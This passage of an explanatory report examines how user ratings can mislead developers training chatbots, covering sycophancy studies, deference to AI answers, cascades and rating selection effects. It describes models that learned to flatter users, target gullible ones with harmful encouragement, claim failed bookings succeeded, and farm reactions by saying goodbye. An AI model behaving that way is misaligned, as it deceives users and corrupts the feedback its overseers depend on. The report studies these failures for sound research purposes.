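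The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove that they were the main one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have played a part. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Measuring how much the ratings contributed would require training the same model without the thumbs reward and changing nothing else, and the account reports no such experiment.

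### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do "49% more often than humans". On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

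The 49% is a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. For general advice questions, the article reports a 48% difference from a human rate of 39%. A relative increase of that size would put the models at about 58%, but a table in the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, gives the models rates of 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. On these questions, the models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

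These rates cover only answers that clearly took a position. For the general advice questions, the researchers excluded 57% to 86% of each model's answers because those answers were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

The study's experiments with 2,405 people are more directly relevant to user ratings. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale.

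| | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

For the imagined disputes, the supportive reply contradicted the community's verdict, so by that standard people gave higher ratings to the worse advice. They also trusted its source more. A developer who rewarded return visits instead of ratings would have favoured the same replies.

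Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, which weakens their conclusion somewhat. They compared the supportive chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, and in the live chats some of those people may not have. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but a balanced answer might have earned ratings as high as the supportive one.

People may also fail to notice flattery, in which case they can't complain about it. When participants in the live chats wrote about their impressions, 7% of those who used the supportive chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical one.

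### Learning which users to flatter

In principle, a model can learn to flatter only the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the users rated the model's answers, and the researchers trained it on the answers rated especially good or bad.

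In the four settings, simulated users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or opinions on politics. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, agree with extreme political views, leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The users could not see the failed booking attempts, so the booking setting combines flattery with the problem the airline's customers had.

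In a further experiment, only 2% of the users seeking personal support rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A test on a hundred typical users would include about two of them, so the average score would hardly change even if the model treated both badly.

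Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the change. For the model that targeted 2% of users, the scores were no different from before training. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training examples, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores. They also had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

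The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote them to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what training can do with such users but not how common they are. The models were also small and are now old. The result for the 2% still matters because it means a developer can't rely on the sensible majority of users to prevent bad behaviour.

### Agreement in preference data

Researchers suspected a link between human ratings and sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently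 among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

An effect that small can still matter after strong optimisation. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 56% of pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives agreement a reward of only 0.24 points. In the earlier example, where the original model agreed with a false belief in 20% of answers, training with β = 1 would raise that share to 24%. Training with β = 10 would raise it to about 74%, if nothing else in the reward offset the effect.

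When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But two of the three rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The reward model nearly always scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

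More recent work also separates deserved from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. They compared HH-RLHF with votes by real users on Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, which contains preferences from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

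| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it concerned valid claims, where a good answer should agree. This counts against the idea that people always reward flattery. But the largest figure in the table comes from real users whose moral claims were invalid, as one would expect if people give higher ratings to answers that excuse them. This result also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, although the three datasets differ in many other ways.

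Removing flattering examples from preference data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred answers agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one in 10.6% of cases. The model still became more sycophantic. The paper suggests that many examples each carried a faint trace of the tendency, depending on which models had written the answers. The approval formula can't explain this result, so user ratings are only one possible source of sycophancy.

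Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other causes of sycophancy. A small model trained with an LLM judge agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question added about 7 points without any training. The second result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse.

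### Giving way to a wrong correction

Sycophancy can also corrupt users' corrections, which seem the most useful of their reactions. Suppose a user asks for a function that excludes US federal holidays, and the model writes one that works. The user says the model forgot Good Friday, which isn't a federal holiday. The model apologises and adds it, and the user says thanks.

In the logs, this looks like a bad answer that the user helpfully corrected and the model then fixed. A developer who rewards the second answer over the first will train the model to make the function wrong. The model's agreement with the user about the holiday adds no evidence, because the model has only repeated what the user believed and so has become what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector.

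Older models gave in easily when users questioned their answers. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants factual and mathematical questions, then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. These results are from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models give in.

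The problem persists as models improve, because a larger share of the corrections they receive will be wrong. Suppose users challenge 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, users will make 80 deserved challenges and 45 mistaken ones, so 36% will be mistaken. If it gets 980 right, they will make 16 deserved challenges and 49 mistaken ones, so 75% will be mistaken. A developer who treated every correction as true would do more damage with the second model than with the first.

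The remedy depends on what the user can know. If the user says their office closes on Good Friday, the model should normally believe them. If they say Good Friday is a federal holiday, the developer can check the official list before using the exchange for training. If there is no such list, the developer can ask the model the same question in a new conversation, without the user's claim. If the model gives its first answer again, it probably changed that answer only because the user disagreed, unless the user had given a good reason.

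### Users who object to flattery

People do complain about flattery when it is blatant enough. Cheng and colleagues mention the public backlash against the GPT-4o update, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched in the days before it withdrew the model. The company also defends the ratings that may have contributed to the problem, saying "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

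The formula supports giving extra weight to complaints about flattering answers. With the numbers from the first column of the earlier table, the best estimate of an answer's quality is 0.4 × (approval − agreement), where each quantity is measured from its average. Suppose an answer's approval is 3 points below average. If the answer was 2 units more agreeable than average, its quality is probably about 2 units below average. If it was 2 units less agreeable, the estimate is only 0.4 units below, because the user may have disliked being contradicted. By the same reasoning, praise for an answer that contradicted the user is stronger evidence of quality than praise for one that agreed.

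Complaints may still protect users only from gross flattery. Suppose people prefer mild flattery to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer a correction to gross flattery 99% of the time. If one flattering answer in ten is gross, the strong dislike of gross flattery outweighs the weak preference for mild flattery, and corrections earn a slightly higher average reward. Gentle training would then reduce flattery overall. Once the gross flattery has disappeared, however, the mild flattery that remains earns more than a correction, and further training will increase it. A developer who saw complaints about flattery fall during such training might conclude that the problem was solved.

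### Comparing answers matched on correctness

A developer can measure how much agreement affects ratings by comparing answers that are equally correct but differ in whether they agree with the user. This requires questions with a known answer, on which users stated a view before the model replied. Suppose the approval rates are as follows.

| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees with the user |
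|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 70% | 20% |

Across the rows, agreement raises approval by 30 points for correct answers and by 50 points for wrong ones. Down the columns, correctness also raises approval, so these users do value the truth. But when a user is wrong, the model has to choose between a correct answer that disagrees, which gets 60% approval, and a wrong answer that agrees, which gets 70%. Training on these ratings would therefore teach the model to agree with users when they are wrong.

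Overall figures can hide this completely. Suppose users are right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 720 of those correctly. On the 200 questions where users are wrong, the model corrects the user on half and agrees with the user on the rest. Across all 1,000 questions, 89% of the approved answers are right, compared with 54% of the others, so approval looks like good evidence that an answer is right. But among the 200 questions where the user was wrong, only 46% of the approved answers are right, compared with 57% of the others, so approval there is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

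Comparisons from ordinary logs can be misleading because users tend to be wrong about harder questions and may rate answers to those questions lower regardless of their content. The developer should also match answers on subject and difficulty, and on length and tone where possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this check by separating valid claims from invalid ones, but the two answers in each pair could still differ in correctness and many other ways.

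A developer can isolate the effect of praise on ratings by taking correct answers and randomly adding a sentence such as "You clearly understand this well" to half of them. The praise doesn't change the facts in an answer, so any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the added sentence. With 1,000 ratings in each group and approval around 60%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, so a rise of ten points would be clear evidence that praise increases approval.

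The developer should make this comparison separately for different kinds of request, since people may welcome a correction to their code and resent one about their marriage. The comparison is also worth repeating after each round of training, because agreement can begin to explain more of the ratings even if the users stay the same. It works only for people who stated a view of their own, so it misses those who had none and adopted the model's.

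## When users adopt the model's judgement

A user with no view of their own may adopt the model's. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Good Friday is a US federal holiday, and believes it when it wrongly says yes. If they then rate the answer's accuracy, they will give it full marks. They are reporting a belief they got from the model, not being polite or rewarding flattery.

Users defer to a model when they accept its judgement in place of their own. Asking users to be frank may get a more honest rating from someone who was only being kind to the chatbot, but it won't change the rating of someone whose own belief has changed, because that person is already being honest.

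### Why sensible people follow others

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that even people who reason perfectly can stop using what they know. In the model, people make the same decision one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. Each has good reason to follow the earlier choices, because the others may have known something. But the result is inefficient, because people copy each other instead of using their own information.

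Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the process its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade starts when a person's best choice is to follow those who chose before them, regardless of their own information. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejections make another rejection more likely.

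In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. The first person follows their own signal. The second also follows their own signal if it agrees with the first decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even with a bad signal, because the two earlier decisions outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third decision and is in the same position as the third person, as is everyone after them.

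With p = 0.7, there is a 79% chance that a cascade has started after only two people. In the long run, 25% of cascades settle on the wrong choice. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of thousands is only slightly more accurate than its first member. If people could see each other's signals and not only their choices, contrary signals would keep adding up and eventually end a wrong cascade.

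### A user who is right 70% of the time

A chatbot's answer can have the same effect as those earlier decisions. For example, a user asks a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at first. Their own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and they believe the model is right 90% of the time. The model answers yes, but their evidence points to no.

The model's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of yes. The user's evidence gives odds of 7 to 3 against. If the two err independently, the combined odds are

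9/1 × 3/7 = 27/7,

or about 3.9 to 1 in favour of yes. A rational user therefore agrees with the model, with 79% confidence. If the user's evidence had said yes too, the odds would have been 21 to 1, and the user would also have agreed. The user agrees in every case, so the agreement is an echo.

However, the private evidence still exists. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 such answers if the model really is right 90% of the time.

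| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's evidence supports the answer | 630 | 30 |
| User's evidence contradicts the answer | 270 | 70 |
| User says the answer is right | 900 | 100 |

A developer who asks users for a verdict gets 1,000 approvals and learns nothing from them. Asking what the users noticed turns up contrary evidence in 340 cases, and the model is wrong in 21% of those, compared with only 5% of the others.

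The difference grows when several users see the same answer. If 20 users have independent evidence and 14 of them notice something that contradicts the answer, it is about 99% likely to be wrong. All 20 would still approve it, and each approval would be reasonable given what that user knew.

Developers can therefore recover evidence by asking users what they observed instead of only whether the code was right. For the working-days function, the developer could ask how many days it returned for last month and how many the payroll showed. A user who got 21 from the function and 20 from the payroll may have decided that the payroll was wrong and approved the code, but the developer can still see the discrepancy from the two numbers.

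Users defer to the model because of how reliable they think it is, and they may overestimate its reliability. If the model were right only 60% of the time on an obscure subject, users who believed it was right 90% of the time would go on approving everything. Their contrary evidence would be even more useful there, since the model would be wrong in 61% of the cases where they had it. A warning that lowered their estimate of the model's accuracy below 70% would make them follow their own evidence, and their verdicts would become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise found that a little new public information can end a cascade.

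The theory assumes that everyone has a private signal. Real users have to look for evidence, and someone who trusts the model may not bother. If they don't look, the developer can't recover anything by asking what they saw.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

Recent experiments suggest that people accept most of an AI's wrong answers, at least on questions they find difficult. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call accepting an AI's answers uncritically "cognitive surrender". They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to show whether people think past their first intuition. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, but did not know that it was programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

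Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's advice only slightly more often when it was right (92.7% of the time) than when it was wrong (79.8%). If users responded the same way to a model that is right 90% of the time, their accepting an answer would raise the chance that it was right to only 91.3%. Their rejecting it would be more informative, lowering the chance to 76.5%.

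People also become less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments using questions that the model usually got wrong. Access to the model's advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of "I don't know" answers only to 8% and accuracy only to 16%.

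Some of those people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out, so the advice replaced their own evidence as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. The developer also loses the "I don't know" answers, which would have shown which users' verdicts to ignore.

Expertise seems to give limited protection against adopting an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers used an AI's labels to make decisions about teaching. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowdworkers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

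*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in some of the plans and drafts that an AI wrote for participants. Participants were generally worse at judging the work with planted errors than the work without them. We would expect this from people who accept most of what they see, since accepting a faultless draft counts as a correct judgement.

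These experiments used puzzles, obscure questions or tasks set by the researchers, and people may check answers more carefully when those answers affect their own lives. People also learn from errors they can see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI, so people will probably defer more as visible errors become rarer.

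Hiding the model's answer helps people keep their own judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong. People who worked through smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers showed less sign of over-reliance, but were also 25 percentage points less accurate on the questions the model got right. That lower accuracy matters to someone who wants the right answer, but a developer who wants evidence about the model gains nothing when people copy its correct answers.

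A compromise is to show people the evidence without the conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with the help of an AI assistant, again on cases where the AI was unsure. On claims the assistant had judged correctly, raters who saw its evidence but not its verdict were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. On claims it had judged incorrectly, seeing the evidence did not make raters less accurate.

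### Ratings of conversations that may mislead people

Real users' ratings also suggest that deference can feel good. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one common pattern, users asked Claude to confirm a doubtful belief, Claude did, and they built on it. The study found the potential for severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations.

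The ratings come from a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

The researchers then looked at conversations that contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or made moral judgements that weren't really theirs. The researchers suggest that people may not realise they hold a false belief, whereas the signs of the other harms often include regret. In some of the 1.5 million conversations, for example, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude that it hadn't sounded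 like them.

This fits the idea that users can't report an error they have come to believe. But the result is partly due to how the conversations were selected. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users, while the signs of the other harms included complaints. Selecting conversations this way would tend to produce high ratings in the first group and low ratings in the second.

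The higher ratings for conversations with only the potential for harm also call for some caution. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it may reflect an answer unrelated to the risk. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from about 75% in late 2024 to about 83% in the second half of 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. A disproportionate share of risky conversations therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall, which could raise their average by up to about four percentage points. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

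Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to take over a user's judgement. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do so, and had a standard Anthropic reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. This selection hardly changed the share of answers that took over. The reward model's training had included honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so one trained only on thumbs ratings might behave differently.

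### How far a conversation changes what people think

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how easily AI changes people's beliefs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The AI moved opinion by about 14 percentage points and beat every group of human persuaders, including elite debaters who had trained against it. It also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

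The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the trained debaters.

People could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A user who writes "I learned so much" therefore gives a developer very little evidence that the answer was accurate.

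Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot with the usual features and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

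The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Even for those who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The median passing mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

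Both results can be true because the users were reading about different things. A remark in an answer about something else barely changes what people think, so it probably won't distort later feedback much. A user who rates an answer has usually asked the question and read the whole reply, which is closer to the open conversation. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and an ordinary answer isn't meant to do that. On the other hand, many users who ask a question don't already hold a firm view that would have to be changed.

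The timing of a rating also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rating given straight after an answer therefore comes when the model's influence is strongest. Asking later may get a more independent view, though some people will have forgotten the answer by then.

People in the covert persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the unmodified version did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so they were detectable only in the average over about 2,000 people.

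### When the model learns from users who learned from it

Deference does more damage when developers train on it, because they then count the model's opinion as evidence for itself. For example, ten users like the one above, whose own evidence is right 70% of the time, might defer to the model and approve its answer. A developer who treats each approval as that user's independent evidence will calculate that the odds of the answer being right have risen from 9 to 1 to about 43,000 to 1, when they are still 9 to 1. If training makes the next model state the answer more confidently, even more users will defer to it.

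Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed this loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, each user keeps making noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. The AI system combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result to them. The users treat the report as independent information, although it contains their earlier beliefs, and the AI system makes the same mistake about what they say next.

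Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI system's. In one trip from the AI system to the users and back, the users multiply the weight of an old belief by λ₂, and the AI system then adds up n copies of it, each multiplied by λ₁. The total weight therefore changes by a factor of

n × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this factor is below 1, old beliefs fade and everyone converges on the true value as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, old beliefs gain weight faster than new measurements arrive, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so early beliefs fade. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so after five trips an early belief is counted about a thousand times.

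The theorem shows that the group settles on a value other than the true one, but not how far off that value is, so the error may be small. If the early measurements have independent errors, the errors will mostly cancel out and the group will become confident in a value close to the true one. The error is more serious when the early beliefs share a bias, for instance because most users got them from the same model. A large number of users doesn't guarantee a serious error either, since people and developers normally give each person less weight in a bigger crowd, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

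They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, which repeatedly consulted a central authority that could read all their opinions. On all four controversial topics, the agents' views converged near one end of the scale. But the agents received no new outside evidence, so the simulation can't show whether such a loop would override good evidence.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

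Something else could have changed on those dates, and the study describes its evidence as preliminary. People can also write about fewer subjects without believing anything false. The mathematics is still a good reason for developers not to count deferential approval as new evidence, but the strength of the loop in practice is uncertain. Outside evidence, such as test results or a payroll record, weakens the loop because it does not come from the model's earlier opinions.

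### Checking one AI with another

A careful user may ask another company's AI the same question and approve the first answer only if the two agree. The two answers may not be independent, however, because many models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. For example, neither answer would account for an office closing on its founder's birthday.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 820 questions, and 98.8% of those shared answers are right. But if the second model repeats 60 of the first one's 100 errors, they agree on 920 questions, and only 93.5% of the shared answers are right. If they make all the same errors, they agree on every question, and 90% of the shared answers are right, the same as for either model alone.

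A user who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent will calculate odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the shared answer. Given those odds, they should ignore any evidence of their own that is less than 98.8% reliable, so the extra check makes them defer more.

Some users in *Who's in Charge?* did something similar in much more troubling circumstances. They had come to believe they had a special cosmic role and often cited other AI systems' replies as further confirmation.

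When a user checks an answer by asking another model, their approval gives the developer little information that it couldn't get by asking that model directly. The check is more useful if the other model can get evidence of its own, for example by running the code or reading the office calendar.

### Asking before the answer and planting errors

The most direct way to find out what users think for themselves is to ask them before they see the answer. A developer could do this with a small sample of users who agree to it. Before showing the working-days function, the interface could ask how many working days the user's office had last month. If the user types 20 and the function returns 21, the mismatch is useful evidence even if the user then decides the function must be right.

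"I don't know" should be one of the options, because people rarely choose it once they have seen an AI's advice. If a user picks it and later approves the model's answer without testing it, the developer should treat the approval as the model's opinion. The method doesn't help if the user has already discussed the question with the model or another AI, so the developer has to ask early.

To measure how often users accept errors because they defer to the model, a developer can test them with some answers that are known to be wrong. Participants should agree beforehand to a test in which some answers will be wrong, and they should see the corrections before they can act on any of the answers. The developer then counts how often they object to wrong answers and to right ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could give their own view first. The table shows what such a test might find,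 with 200 wrong and 200 right answers in each group. The last two rows apply the results to a model that is normally right 90% of the time.

| | Own view first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong answers | 90 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Objections to right answers | 20 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Chance that an answer is right after an objection | 66.7% | 69.2% |

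Here, users catch more than twice as many errors when they give their own view first. An objection from either group is about equally informative, but users who give their view first object much more often. Approvals from either group are still weak evidence, because even these users miss more than half of the errors.

The result will probably be too optimistic, since people who know that some answers are wrong will look more carefully than usual. Mistakes that a researcher invents may also be easier to spot than ones the model makes naturally, so the developer should use real mistakes from the model's past answers where possible.

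## Who gives feedback and who stays silent

Even if every user who rated an answer checked it, formed their own opinion and rated honestly, the average rating could still be far from the average quality of the answers. This is because most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. This distortion is called a selection effect.

### Three sets of ratings for the same quality

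Suppose a model answers well in 800 of 1,000 conversations. Users are satisfied exactly when the answer is good, and every rating is accurate. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond, the developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive.

The same answers could also score 95% if most unhappy users leave without giving feedback, so that perhaps 1% of them respond, compared with 5% of satisfied users.

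Suppose the developer of the model with the 44% score releases a new version with a friendlier sign-off. The sign-off doubles the share of satisfied users who respond, which raises the score to 62% even though the answers are no better.

| | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive ratings | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy users complain | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 | 44% | 80% |
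| Unhappy users leave | 5% | 1% | 40 | 2 | 95% | 80% |
| Friendlier sign-off | 4% | 10% | 32 | 20 | 62% | 80% |

The general rule is that

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (good answers / bad answers) × (r₊ / r₋),

where r₊ and r₋ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who rate. The ratings match the true quality only if the two shares are equal. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a million conversations with the same response rates would still produce a score of 44%.

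Each rating in these examples correctly shows whether its answer is good or bad. None of them merely echoes the model, and a developer could safely use them to find good and bad answers. But it would be a mistake to treat the raters as typical users. The lack of a rating also reveals very little here: 81% of unrated answers are good when unhappy users complain, and 79% are good when unhappy users leave.

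### A chatbot that earned more hearts

Something like the friendlier sign-off has happened in a real product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, the hearts users can add to a message by holding a finger on it. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, and counted every message without one as a negative example, even though nearly all good answers get no heart. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, since people rarely give a refusal a heart.

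They then trained versions of the chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, was 16% lower.

Part of the explanation is that people often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The new version used the word in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. It also became more cheerful, which some users may have preferred. The number of hearts alone can't show how much of the increase came from happier users and how much from users who were more willing to click.

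### Users who leave and users who stay

Two studies offer some direct evidence that unhappy users leave. In Han and colleagues' data, a thumbs-down rate ten percentage points higher on someone's first day was associated with 7% lower odds that they were still active in the second week. Nam and colleagues found that developers who stopped using Google's coding assistant had written more negative messages in the preceding weeks, though the correlation was only 0.15. Neither study shows that bad answers caused people to leave.

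A product can appear to improve simply because dissatisfied users leave faster than satisfied ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and each month 5% of the satisfied users and 30% of the others leave. After three months, about 600 satisfied and 103 dissatisfied users remain. If all of them rate the product, measured satisfaction will have risen from 70% to 85%, although the product has not changed.

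When users leave, developers also lose evidence of harm. In 0.018% of conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound because someone who regrets a message they sent may never come back to say so.

Researchers can add to the problem when they clean their data. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, a threshold they based on the median. The cutoff sensibly removed people who had only typed a greeting to try the tool, but it also removed anyone who gave up after a few bad answers.

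Heavy users dominate any count of conversations. Suppose 90 people use a chatbot once a week and ten people use it 30 times a week. The model satisfies the heavy users 90% of the time and the light users 50% of the time. Then 81% of conversations are satisfactory, but the average user's satisfaction rate is only 54%. Both figures are correct, so the developer has to decide which one matters. Counting messages adds another distortion, since conversations with negative remarks in Nam and colleagues' data ran about ten turns, compared with six for those with positive remarks. One frustrated person can therefore supply several complaints about the same fault.

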